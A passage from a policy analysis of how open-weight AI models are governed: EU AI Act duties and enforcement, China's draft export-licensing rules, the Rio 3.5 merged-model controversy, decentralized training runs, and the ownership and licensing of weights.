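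A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof, and contesting the presumption does not suspend its duties. It cannot cite promised safeguards as grounds.

This standard suits open weights poorly because it moves as the best models improve. The developer of an open model that trails closed ones by several months could argue that the model is not among the most advanced. But the model could help an attacker just as much as if it were the most advanced available. The Commission could reject the developer's argument, since it also considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold.

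### Before and after publication

Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the publisher of an open model with systemic risk has the same four additional duties as a closed developer:

- **Testing:** evaluate the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.
- **Risk reduction:** assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level.
- **Incident reports:** tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, about serious incidents without undue delay.
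- **Security:** protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse.

These duties begin with the main training run and continue as long as the model is available and in use. Before publication, an open developer can carry out all four as well as a closed one. After publication, the developer can still test its own copy against new attacks, but it will hear about an incident involving someone else's copy only if the victim, a researcher or the press reports it. Protecting the weights against theft is pointless once anyone can download them.

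The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out how to comply. Independent experts Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter. Companies that sign must adopt a written safety framework, complete a full risk assessment before the model reaches the market and monitor its risks continuously, according to the law firm Kennedys. Independent evaluators must also test the model unless, according to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

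The Code acknowledges that misuse is difficult to monitor after an open release. As Özcan and colleagues summarise it, the Code encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling downstream users about the risks. The developer of a model like K3 could fine-tune a version for harmful purposes and test it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, then give the results to hosts. This is sensible advice, but it means that assessment before release matters far more than it does for a closed model, whose developer can correct a mistake later.

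The European Commission lists Mistral, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties. They must show in another way that they comply, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

### The one-third test for modified models

The Act does not specify when someone who changes a model becomes the provider of the result. The Commission's answer is that the change must significantly affect the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As an indication, it uses the condition

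M > C / 3

where M is the training compute used for the modification and C is the training compute of the original model. For the invented model above, C is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the limit is 4 × 10²⁴. The table applies the usual formula to three modifications that adjust all the active parameters.

| Modification | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the original | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
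| Adapting the model to a hospital's reports | 1 billion | 3 × 10²⁰ | 0.0025% | No |
| Improving its command of a language | 500 billion | 1.5 × 10²³ | 1.25% | No |
| Extensive further training | 15 trillion | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | 37.5% | Yes |

The original and modified models have the same number of parameters, so the test depends only on the number of training tokens. To meet it, the modifier has to train on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, which here means over 13 trillion. Almost nobody who fine-tunes a model comes close, and the Commission says that few current modifications may meet the test.

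Someone who passes the limit usually has to document only the modification and its training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet all the duties for such models.

If the modifier cannot find out or estimate C, the limit becomes one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. This can produce odd results if, for example, a model without systemic risk took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A modifier who knows that figure may use up to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but one who cannot find out or estimate it may use only about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, one-ninetieth as much. The open-source exemption makes modifiers more likely to lack the figure, because the publisher does not have to prepare the technical documentation that would normally include it.

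The test is a poor measure of danger. Even the longest fine-tuning attempts in *Deep Ignorance* used only 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning the invented model on that many tokens would take 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/44,000 of the limit. A group that fine-tuned K3 for attacks would therefore have none of a provider's duties under this test, though it might well be committing a crime.

The Commission's reasoning provides a partial answer. The Commission makes those who modify a model heavily responsible because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large changes will affect the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee smaller changes, including the removal of safeguards, which takes little compute, and allow for them before publication. This duty is practical to enforce, but it does not stop a particular modifier.

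The guidelines count the training compute behind all the weights that go into a merged model, even though merging takes almost none. Suppose two companies download an open model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and each trains it further with 1.5 × 10²⁴. Each company's model then has a total of 9.5 × 10²⁴, below the threshold for systemic risk. If someone then averages the two sets of weights on one computer, the merged model has a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, counting the shared original once, and is above the threshold.

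It is unclear who would be responsible for the merged model. Each company added about 19% to the original, well under a third. The person who merged the models added only about 16% to either company's version, even if the other company's training counts as part of the modification. The Commission could argue that crossing the threshold is itself a significant change, but the guidelines do not address this case.

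### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now use four powers, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out by article:

1. It can demand documents and information (Article 91).
2. It can evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92).
3. It can order a provider to comply, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93). The two sides normally hold a structured dialogue first, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission may make binding.
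4. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). It can also fine a provider for misleading answers or for refusing access.

€15 million is the higher figure for any company with a turnover below €500 million, so the maximum fine takes the largest share of turnover from small developers. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of that amount.

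The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", Cornelißen reports. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk,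 2026).

Virkkunen did not name the companies that received the August requests, so open-weight developers may have been among them. The Commission does not appear to have fined any open-weight developer or ordered one to withdraw a model by early December. The EU is also testing Chinese open-weight models to learn what they can and cannot do, as part of its work on cybersecurity (Chang, 2026, *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models*). The report does not describe the tests as an investigation of the models' developers.

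A recent amendment, the AI Omnibus, mainly affects other parts of the Act and did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. It postponed rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and for those built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

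Enforcing the rules against foreign developers will be harder. A developer outside the EU that does not qualify for the open-source exemption must appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission can contact that representative, but the developer may have no assets in the EU to seize. If Moonshot refused to pay a fine, the Commission's main leverage would be the company's wish to keep European customers.

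A foreign developer can also state clearly that its model may not be distributed or used in the EU. If a German company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the German company becomes the model's provider. It would have to publish a summary of training data it had never seen, so it would have good reason to choose another model.

### What "recall" can mean for published weights

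The terms come from product safety law, where a manufacturer can take unsold goods off the shelves and ask customers to return the rest. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as preventing a system that is in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall means getting a system back from those who already have it, taking it out of service, or disabling it. The table compares what a provider could do under each order.

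| Order | Closed model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Block certain functions or customers | Block downloads from the EU, though people there can get copies elsewhere |
| Withdrawal | Stop offering the model in the EU | Delete its own download page, though other repositories may keep theirs |
| Recall | Switch the model off for existing customers | Ask known users to delete their copies and end any agreements with hosts |

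A recall of K3 would still have some effect, because much of the commercial use in Europe would probably stop if Moonshot ended its agreements with the large hosts. Recalling a small model released under a permissive licence would have almost no effect.

The order would also go to Moonshot, because a repository that only stores the files is not the provider. Moonshot could ask Hugging Face to remove copies that others had uploaded. If it refused to cooperate, the Commission would need another legal basis to act against the host. The Digital Services Act, which requires hosting services to deal with reports of illegal content, might provide one, but this is untested for model weights.

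The Commission's powers are therefore most useful before publication. It can evaluate models before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). If it learned of a dangerous model at the start of training, it could test the model and seek a delay before anyone outside the developer had a copy. This would take staff, and the evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

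### Criticism from developers and safety researchers

Meta, long one of the main American publishers of open weights, refused to sign the Code, PPC Land reported in July 2025. It said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission can reply that signing is voluntary and that Meta may show compliance in another way. That reply addresses the complaint about overreach better than the one about uncertainty, because a company that does not sign must work out for itself what the Commission will accept.

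Developers of open models can also reasonably object that the law holds them responsible for risks throughout a model's life, even though they lose control of it on the day they release it. The Code partly answers this objection by emphasising work before release. It would help if the Commission also stated what it expects after release, such as a public address for incident reports and repeated tests of the published version.

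By contrast, safety researchers Özcan and colleagues warn against a two-tier system in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny while equally capable open ones are released with minimal oversight. The Act's text avoids this by giving no exemption to open models with systemic risk. But it could still happen if regulators accept that monitoring these models is impossible and do not ask for stronger evidence before release to compensate.

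A more general criticism is that the Act relies too heavily on developers' own claims. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. They also want the Commission to follow up its information requests, if necessary with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The Commission already has the legal powers to do this, and developers have a reason to answer accurately because they can be fined for misleading answers. Outsiders can also repeat many of the tests on open models once the weights are published, but by then it is too late to prevent the release.

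## China: registration and licensing before weights leave the country

The European Commission can order Moonshot to withdraw a model, but it has little power to enforce that order against a company in Beijing. The Chinese government could block the upload. On 16 October 2026 it began to require companies to register certain AI technologies before exporting them, and it proposed export licences for the most advanced models. Companies that publish weights would get the licence almost automatically.

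### A draft list and a duty already in force

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export (prohibited) or may export only with a licence (restricted). Companies may freely export technologies that are not listed. In Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), the commerce and science ministries propose adding 40 technologies to the catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November.

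The announcement also created a registration duty, which took effect the same day and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. Before exporting any technology on the draft list, which the ministries may still change, a company has to register the export on the ministry's website. The duty also covers exports that were already under way.

The ministry had published neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue by 28 October, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an entry-by-entry explainer of the draft. It does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. A long gap between draft and final version would not be unusual. The ministry released the draft of the previous revision in late 2022 and the final version on 21 December 2023, according to *因时而变* (段, 鲁 and colleagues, 2024), a law firm's review of that revision. It narrowed several entries on advanced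 technologies after companies commented on that draft, so the tests for AI models may also change.

A separate Chinese export control law could apply in addition to the catalogue. *AI 企业出海（三）* (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026) explains that this law covers dual-use items and only partly overlaps with the catalogue.

### When a model counts as restricted

Under the draft, a large model is restricted if it meets any one of three tests:

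- Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

Training data can also put a model on the list. The draft would ban exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Both terms come from China's Data Security Law of 2021. Core data bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy or major public interests. Important data is a broader class of data that could endanger national security or the public interest if leaked. A small medical model trained on sensitive national health records could therefore need a licence even though a far more capable model trained on public web pages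 might not. Published weights reveal little about training data, so officials would have to check developers' records to enforce these rules.

Two further entries concern hacking. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson listed AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code as prohibited, and AI-assisted discovery of software flaws as restricted. A strong general model can do both to some extent. If officials applied the first entry to every model that can write and alter malicious code, they could forbid the publication of a general model like Kimi K3. Applying it only to tools built for that purpose would exclude general models and resemble the primary-purpose test in the cybercrime conventions.

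### Kimi K2 and K3 under the three tests

Moonshot's own figures for K2, the generation before K3, are one trillion parameters in total, 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is 3% of the compute threshold, and K2 has half the parameters that the size test requires. Only a top-ten ranking could have made it a restricted model.

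K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it clearly meets the size test. Its training compute is less certain. K3 uses 16 of its 896 groups of weights at a time. If all its weights were in the 896 groups, 50 billion would be active (2.8 trillion × 16/896). The real number is higher, because the model uses some weights for every token. If we assume that 100 billion are active and that Moonshot trained K3 on 40 trillion tokens, training took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but only about a quarter of the Chinese threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. To reach the Chinese threshold with 100 billion active parameters, Moonshot would have needed about 167 trillion tokens, nearly eleven times as many as for K2. K3 is therefore probably restricted because of its size, not its compute.

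K3 may also have passed the ranking test. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that in July it ranked first on a front-end coding leaderboard, where developers compare models without knowing which is which. But the draft's definition leaves unclear which evaluations count and whether a high rank on one is enough.

A rule based only on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as the American rule of January 2025 largely was, would also miss many American models. Anthropic stated in December 2026 that most of its models from that year took fewer operations than that to train.

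The Chinese draft partly makes up for this with two other tests that do not depend on compute, though both have weaknesses. The size test is the easiest to check because anyone can count the parameters in a published file. It is also easy to avoid, since a developer can build a model with 1.9 trillion parameters and train it for longer. The test could also cover derived models that differ little from the original. If a Chinese hospital fine-tuned K3 on its own records and published the result, the new model would still have 2.8 trillion parameters, and the hospital might need to register it unless officials treated it as already public technology.

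The ranking test follows ability more closely and does not need updating as models improve. But it compares a model with its competitors instead of measuring what it can do. A Chinese model could drop out of the top ten shortly before its release because American companies had launched several stronger ones, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker as before.

### Open release, online access and local copies

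The controls do not apply to technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, including K3, whose weights came out in July. They do apply to new releases, but the spokesperson said that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for "automatic licensing and other facilitation measures", so that companies could in practice export as soon as they reported.

How the rules treat other ways of selling a model abroad depends on whether restricted technology leaves China. The table applies the spokesperson's answers to a Chinese developer with a restricted model.

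| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access abroad through an API, app or website | Not an export of the model |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices abroad | Not an export of the model |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs the model on a foreign bank's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Publishes new weights for anyone to download | Automatic licence |
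| Shares weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The line between access and transfer is clearer in China than in the United States, where the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic treated access by foreigners as needing a licence. This distinction also suits Chinese companies commercially. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba could keep expanding abroad while Beijing gained more oversight of sensitive transfers. The exception for lightweight versions fits the distinction less well, because a copy of some weights leaves China. Officials presumably regard these versions as too weak to matter.

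The draft, like the American rule of January 2025, would make it easier to give a model to everyone than to one foreign customer. A bank in Brazil that wanted a private copy of an unpublished model would have to wait for an ordinary licence, but it could download the same model at once if the developer published it. Unlike American officials under the January 2025 rule, Chinese officials would receive a report before a model was published.

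The spokesperson did not define open-source release. Chinese officials generally call open-weight models open source, but a model whose licence has commercial conditions, like K3's, could be a borderline case. The spokesperson also did not mention an exception for open models trained on important data. Officials would have to decide whether the developer of such a model could use the automatic procedure or needed an ordinary licence. Models trained on core data could not use the automatic procedure, because they are prohibited technology, for which no licence is available.

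### What companies have to register

The temporary duty applies in four situations:

1. A company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, for example by selling the intellectual property.
2. A company licenses technology in China for use abroad.
3. The owner of technology in China, or the person who actually controls it, changes to a foreign party.
4. The commerce ministry requires registration in some other case, for example by sending a notice.

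Publishing weights fits the second situation, since an open licence lets people abroad use the model. The first and third go further than a rule on downloads because they cover ownership, even if nobody transfers a file. If an American investor bought control of a Chinese laboratory with a model on the list, the laboratory would have to register the change even if the weights stayed on a server in Beijing. The state has a reason to want to know about such a purchase, because the investor could later decide whether to publish the weights and under what licence. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) cites a trade lawyer, Ting Peng, who expects the requirement to affect cross-border investments and corporate deals.

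The fourth situation lets the ministry extend the duty to a particular case without amending the announcement, a power similar to the one American regulators exercise through "is informed" letters.

Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The registration form covers the exporter and recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected price. These questions suit a sale to one customer, but a company that publishes weights cannot name the recipients, the destination is the whole world, and the price is often zero. The announcement does not require test results, so an official could learn that a release was coming without learning whether the model could carry out a cyberattack.

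Two developers completed the process within about a week. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions, but MiniMax confirmed its registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day. The business news service 第一财经 reported in *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026) that this registration covered models MiniMax had recently released and models it expected to release.

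Registration is not a licence, though news reports called this an approval. The announcement gives no grounds for refusing a registration. It also sets no penalty for companies that fail to register, although the duty is based on China's Foreign Trade Law. The DeepSeek and MiniMax cases show that registration need not delay a release, but not how officials would treat a model that worried them.

### What the state gains from an automatic licence

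A permit that officials almost always grant still gives the state early notice. MiniMax registered some models before releasing them, so the ministry knew of them before the public did. American encryption rules let a publisher send the notice at the moment of publication, which left no time for anyone to examine the code beforehand. The Chinese procedure could leave time for an examination, but only if companies register well before release or the ministry holds the application. When officials grant permission as soon as a company reports, the notice could be as short as a day.

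The licence would also make it an offence for a company to publish a listed model without permission. Officials would not need to prove that the model was dangerous.

The greatest potential benefit is that the ministry could refuse to let a model's weights leave the country. Suppose Moonshot trained a successor to K3 that completed every step of the simulated network attack in the British and American tests. The ministry could take the application out of the automatic procedure and ask for safety tests, or refuse it. Moonshot could still sell access abroad, since hosted access would not count as an export of the model. A refusal would therefore keep the model closed without taking it off the market, and Moonshot might even earn more from it. For the state, a refusal would have far fewer drawbacks than a ban on the model.

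A refusal would not affect K3 or any other model that people have already downloaded. It might also not cover a model that a Chinese company trained entirely on servers abroad, because no technology would have left China. The ministry could try to cover such a model by issuing a notice.

The licence may not add much power. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the government could already stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means. The licence mainly turns an informal power into a routine with written criteria, whereas in the United States a licence to publish would be a major new power that courts might strike down. The routine helps companies plan. It would also help other governments if China ever joined a treaty that required notice before publication, because China would already have an office that receives the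 notices.

### What Beijing wants from the rules

One reading is that the government wants open release to continue. Cheung and Wang, writing two months before the announcement, describe open weights as a response to China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. When Chinese companies publish their models, developers around the world help improve them and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to run them. Chinese banks, ministries and the military can also run the models offline. Official praise for K3 supports this reading too. In July the state newspaper 科技日报's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) called K3 a new step for Chinese AI and stressed its record size. That size would have put it on the draft list three months later.

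The automatic licence fits this reading well. So does the promise of extra help for exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, reported by 谢 and 黄 (2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. But a government that only wanted to encourage publication could have exempted it entirely, as the United States did.

The licence makes more sense as part of a tiered system. At a roundtable at China's Supreme People's Court in May, the scholar Chen Bing proposed one with three levels. Basic open-source technology would only require its developers to file a notice, frontier technology would be subject to export controls and a security assessment, and technology central to national security would in principle stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted to bar publication of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in software.

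The draft has a similar structure but is milder. It puts frontier models on the restricted list, as Chen suggested, but a developer that publishes one gets an automatic licence with no security assessment. Companies may have influenced this. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations said officials had changed the control points for some AI entries after the first draft, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. By July, the ministry had begun talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models.

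Others see the draft as a move in the trade dispute with the United States. It came soon after Xi Jinping visited the US, where the two countries agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and begin talks on AI. Wendy Cutler of the Asia Society Policy Institute said the draft showed how fragile the truce was and warned that Washington might retaliate. The ministry calls the revision routine and denies that it targets any country. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, defends the revision in less neutral terms. It quotes the economist Cui Fan, who complains of countries that restrict China's research while forcing it to hand over technology, and says that updating the catalogue keeps others from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies.

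Bargaining is a plausible motive for the package as a whole, especially the solar entries, since Chinese companies lead that industry and foreign manufacturers want their methods. It doesn't explain the treatment of open weights well. A threat to withhold models has little force while anyone in the United States can download them, and the draft would make it easy for Chinese companies to keep publishing them. The threat would become credible only if Beijing stopped granting the licences automatically.

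Tiered control therefore seems the best explanation of the AI entries, with loose controls on open release for now. Webster thinks cyber threats to China's own interests could lead officials to tighten them, but that a threat from political dissidents is much less likely to do so because the state already monitors its domestic internet closely. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, since few people have the hardware to run them at a dangerous scale and the United States already has stronger models. That argument comes from a company that publishes its weights, and it will weaken as developers distil large models into smaller ones.

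## Shared models: who contributes to weights and who owns them

China's registration duty assumes that a model has an owner who decides whether to publish it. That is true of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's models, but it is less clear when universities share the work, when a city government blends other developers' models, or when strangers train a model together on their own computers.

### Apertus and BLOOM

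Apertus is a public language model from Switzerland. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it on 2 September 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and its training data covers more than 1,800 languages. An update, Apertus 1.5, followed in July 2026.

A rule aimed at "the developer" would be easy to apply to Apertus, because its contributors are public institutions in one country and either university could have objected to the release.

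Its forerunner BLOOM is a harder case. More than 1,000 researchers from many countries built this 176-billion-parameter model in 2021 and 2022 through BigScience, a research workshop coordinated by the company Hugging Face. They trained it on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Most of the researchers could not have stopped the release, but France could have by refusing the computing time, and Hugging Face could have by withholding the finished files. A regulator would therefore have done best to approach the supercomputer's owner or the project's coordinator. EU law typically deals with a consortium through its coordinator.

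### Rio de Janeiro's merged model

In June 2026 Rio de Janeiro's municipal IT company, IplanRio, published Rio 3.5 Open, a model with 397 billion parameters. IplanRio said it had trained the model itself, starting from Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. On 14 June Nex-AGI, a laboratory in Shanghai, said that the weights were a blend of Qwen and Nex-AGI's own model, Nex-N2-Pro, which IplanRio had not credited.

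Merging two models can be as simple as averaging their weights. If a given weight is 0.10 in Qwen and 0.20 in Nex, a blend of 40% Qwen and 60% Nex sets it to 0.16. Nex-AGI tested for this by checking whether

Rio − Qwen ≈ α × (Nex − Qwen)

held throughout the model, where α is Nex's share of the blend. AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026), a programmer's blog post, reproduces the results. In four groups of weights α came out between 0.57 and 0.59, and the two differences pointed in almost exactly the same direction. Substantial further training by IplanRio would have disturbed this pattern. Nex-AGI also removed the built-in instruction that gave the model its name and asked it 120 questions about its identity. The name "Nex" appeared in 95 answers and "Rio" in none.

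Nex-AGI had an interest in the result, but IplanRio confirmed the merge to Gonçalves (2026), in *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA*. IplanRio said staff had published test files by mistake instead of the final version, which had received further training. In the corrected description in *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, prefeitura-rio credits both models, apologises and promises to publish the right weights.

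Only IplanRio could have stopped this release, since Alibaba and Nex-AGI had already allowed anyone to modify and republish their models. But IplanRio had done little of the work that produced the published files. Alibaba had done most of the training, because Nex-AGI's *Nex-N2-Pro* is a further-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. IplanRio would have had to refer a regulator's questions about training data or compute to the two Chinese developers. The EU's test for modifiers also does not settle who is responsible for a merged model.

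The correction did not reach every copy. *Rio-3.5-Open-397B GGUF Quants*, a page offering compressed versions, stayed up with a warning after the city took the original offline. Manusagents' *Rio 3.5 Open 397B* repeats the city's first description, which leaves out Nex. *Rio 3.5 Open 397B GGUF*, another converted version, adds the missing credit and changes the licence label from MIT to Apache 2.0 to match the two source models.

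### Training over the internet

Developers normally train a large model in one data centre because the chips have to exchange results after every step, and home and office connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that the simplest method would take 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Recent projects avoid this problem by exchanging less data or exchanging it less often.

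Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a model that the organisation Covenant AI trained in this way. Anyone could join, without approval, but participants were expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. The work went in rounds:

1. Each participant took the current model and trained it for 30 steps on an assigned part of the data.
2. It uploaded a summary of the changes, compressed more than 146 times.
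3. A validator, a program that checks contributions, tested whether a sample of the changes improved the model and chose which ones to use.
4. All participants downloaded the chosen changes and applied them, so that everyone again had the same model.

A blockchain, a shared public ledger, coordinated the run and participants' rewards. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports about 20 participants, while BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports more than 70. The counts may differ because participants came and went.

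Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, took another approach with Pluralis-8B, splitting the model into seven consecutive parts and giving each contributor only one. Over 40 days, 330 contributing machines, most with consumer graphics cards, processed 500 billion tokens. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The system got 63% as much training out of each unit of computing power as a conventional data centre would have.

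The compute figures in the table come from the usual formula, 6ND.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with the hardware |
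| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Anyone, through a gatekeeper |

Covenant-72B, the largest of these, used about a sixth as much compute as Kimi K2 and a twentieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Shared training is therefore years behind the frontier, and rules for the most advanced models don't need to cover it yet. That could change, as BlockEden.xyz reported plans in April for a trillion-parameter run on the same network. It called the plans a bet that the network's system of rewards matters more than the people who built it. If that is right, a run could continue after a government had shut down its organisers.

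### Whom a rule on "the developer" would reach

| Model | Who contributed | Who could have stopped the release | Who has a claim to own it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Two universities and a supercomputing centre | The universities | The Swiss institutions |
| BLOOM | Over 1,000 researchers, Hugging Face and France | Hugging Face, or France before training | Unclear |
| Rio 3.5 Open | Alibaba, Nex-AGI and IplanRio | IplanRio | IplanRio, at most for its own changes |
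| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI and outside participants | Nobody, once participants had full copies | Covenant AI and perhaps the participants |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis and 330 machines' owners | Pluralis | The contributors collectively, in its makers' view |

Every participant in Covenant-72B had to hold the whole model to train it. Covenant AI could have closed its own download page, but any participant could still have published the latest copy. So a ban on publishing would have had to bind all of them, including any who took part anonymously from abroad.

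Pluralis-8B looks more dispersed but is easier to control. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has the full weights, but one program, the Authorizer, admits every machine to the run, and services that Pluralis hosts save copies of the model's state. A government could therefore direct an order at Pluralis.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a stricter design, in which contributors train and run a model together but none of them can ever assemble its weights. Such a model would not be open-weight, because there would be nothing to download. Rules on publishing and possession would not cover it, and a rule on hosts would have to apply to every machine in the network.

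For most shared models, a rule would work better if it applied to whoever first publishes the complete weights, regardless of who trained them. Such a rule would have correctly identified IplanRio and Hugging Face. For open training runs, it would also need to bind the organiser before training begins, because by the end too many people have the weights.

### What it means to own weights

A person who claims to own weights can rely on copyright, trade secrecy or a contract. All three offer less protection once the weights are public.

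**Copyright** protects original works by human authors. People write the training code, but software sets each weight. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) finds no settled precedent but considers weights less likely than source code to qualify. Copyright law also varies by country, so a Brazilian court could protect weights that an American court would not. Someone who only lends chips to a training run has an especially weak claim to authorship.

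**Trade secrecy** is a stronger basis for owning weights before they are published. World Trade Organization rules require members to protect information that is secret, is valuable because it is secret, and has a holder who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unpublished weights fit this description well, and their holder can sue someone who steals them. Publication permanently ends this protection. In an open run like Covenant-72B, the weights may never be protected, because each newcomer receives a full copy.

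Contracts bind only those who accept them. A company that signs an agreement with Moonshot to sell access to Kimi K3 has to follow it, but someone who gets the model's weights from a friend may not have agreed to any terms.

Legal title is therefore a poor basis for an international rule. If a treaty placed duties on "the owner", each publisher could argue that nobody owns the weights. It would be safer to define the owner as whoever has the power to decide whether to release them, which is a question of fact rather than of legal title.

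### Permissive licences and licences that limit use

A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change and sell a model for any purpose. Its conditions mainly concern credit. Anyone who passes the model on must include the licence, mark changed files and keep the existing notices. Rio's first release listed only the MIT licence. According to AkitaOnRails, the city could apply that licence to its own additions but could not use it to remove the Apache conditions on the other two models.

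BLOOM came with a Responsible AI Licence, which forbids certain uses and requires people who distribute derived models to pass the restrictions on. Meta's Llama licence also forbids certain uses. These licences address misuse directly, but they do not count as open source because they restrict how the models can be used.

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. About 61% had permissive licences, and only 21% mentioned a policy on acceptable use. Some developers try to combine a permissive licence with a usage policy. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, most of which have an Apache licence, but the models' pages do not mention the policy. Chae and colleagues argue that such a policy has little legal force, because the Apache licence has already granted broad rights without limits on use. American courts are also sceptical of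 terms that a website links to without making sure users notice them.

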